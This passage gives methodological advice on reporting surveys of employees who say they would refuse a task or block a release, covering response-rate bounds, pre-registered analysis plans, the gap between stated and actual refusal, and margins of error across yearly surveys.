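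The response rate should come next, with the number of people invited and the number who answered. With 400 answers from 2,000 invitations, a reader can work out the range of 6 to 86 per cent. Manski (2016), in *Credible interval estimates for official statistics with survey nonresponse*, observes that even government agencies commonly publish single figures without any measure of error, and reviews methods that give ranges without assuming anything about the missing answers. Researchers who prefer a weighted figure can print it beside the range and state their assumptions.

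Readers should also be able to check that the researchers chose their analysis before seeing the answers. The researchers can make this possible by publishing a dated plan that defines refusal, lists the groups they will compare and gives the rules for excluding respondents.

Researchers who report the share of employees who "would refuse" should adjust for the difference between what people say and what they do. This adjustment requires estimates of how many would actually refuse among those who said they would and among those who said they wouldn't. The researchers should report both rates, explain where they came from, and give results for higher and lower values. If they have no basis for choosing the rates, they should write "said they would refuse" instead. If they claim that staff could stop a release, they should also state how many people the task requires, how many refusals would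 block it, and whether the calculation treats those refusals as independent.

A single survey describes one moment, so the same questions should go to the same kinds of staff every year or so. Small changes will mean little. If in one year 30 per cent of 400 respondents say they would refuse, and in the next 36 per cent of another 400 do, the six-point rise is within the margin of error of about 6.5 points, even if both groups are random samples. A reader should also check whether the response rate changed between the two surveys.
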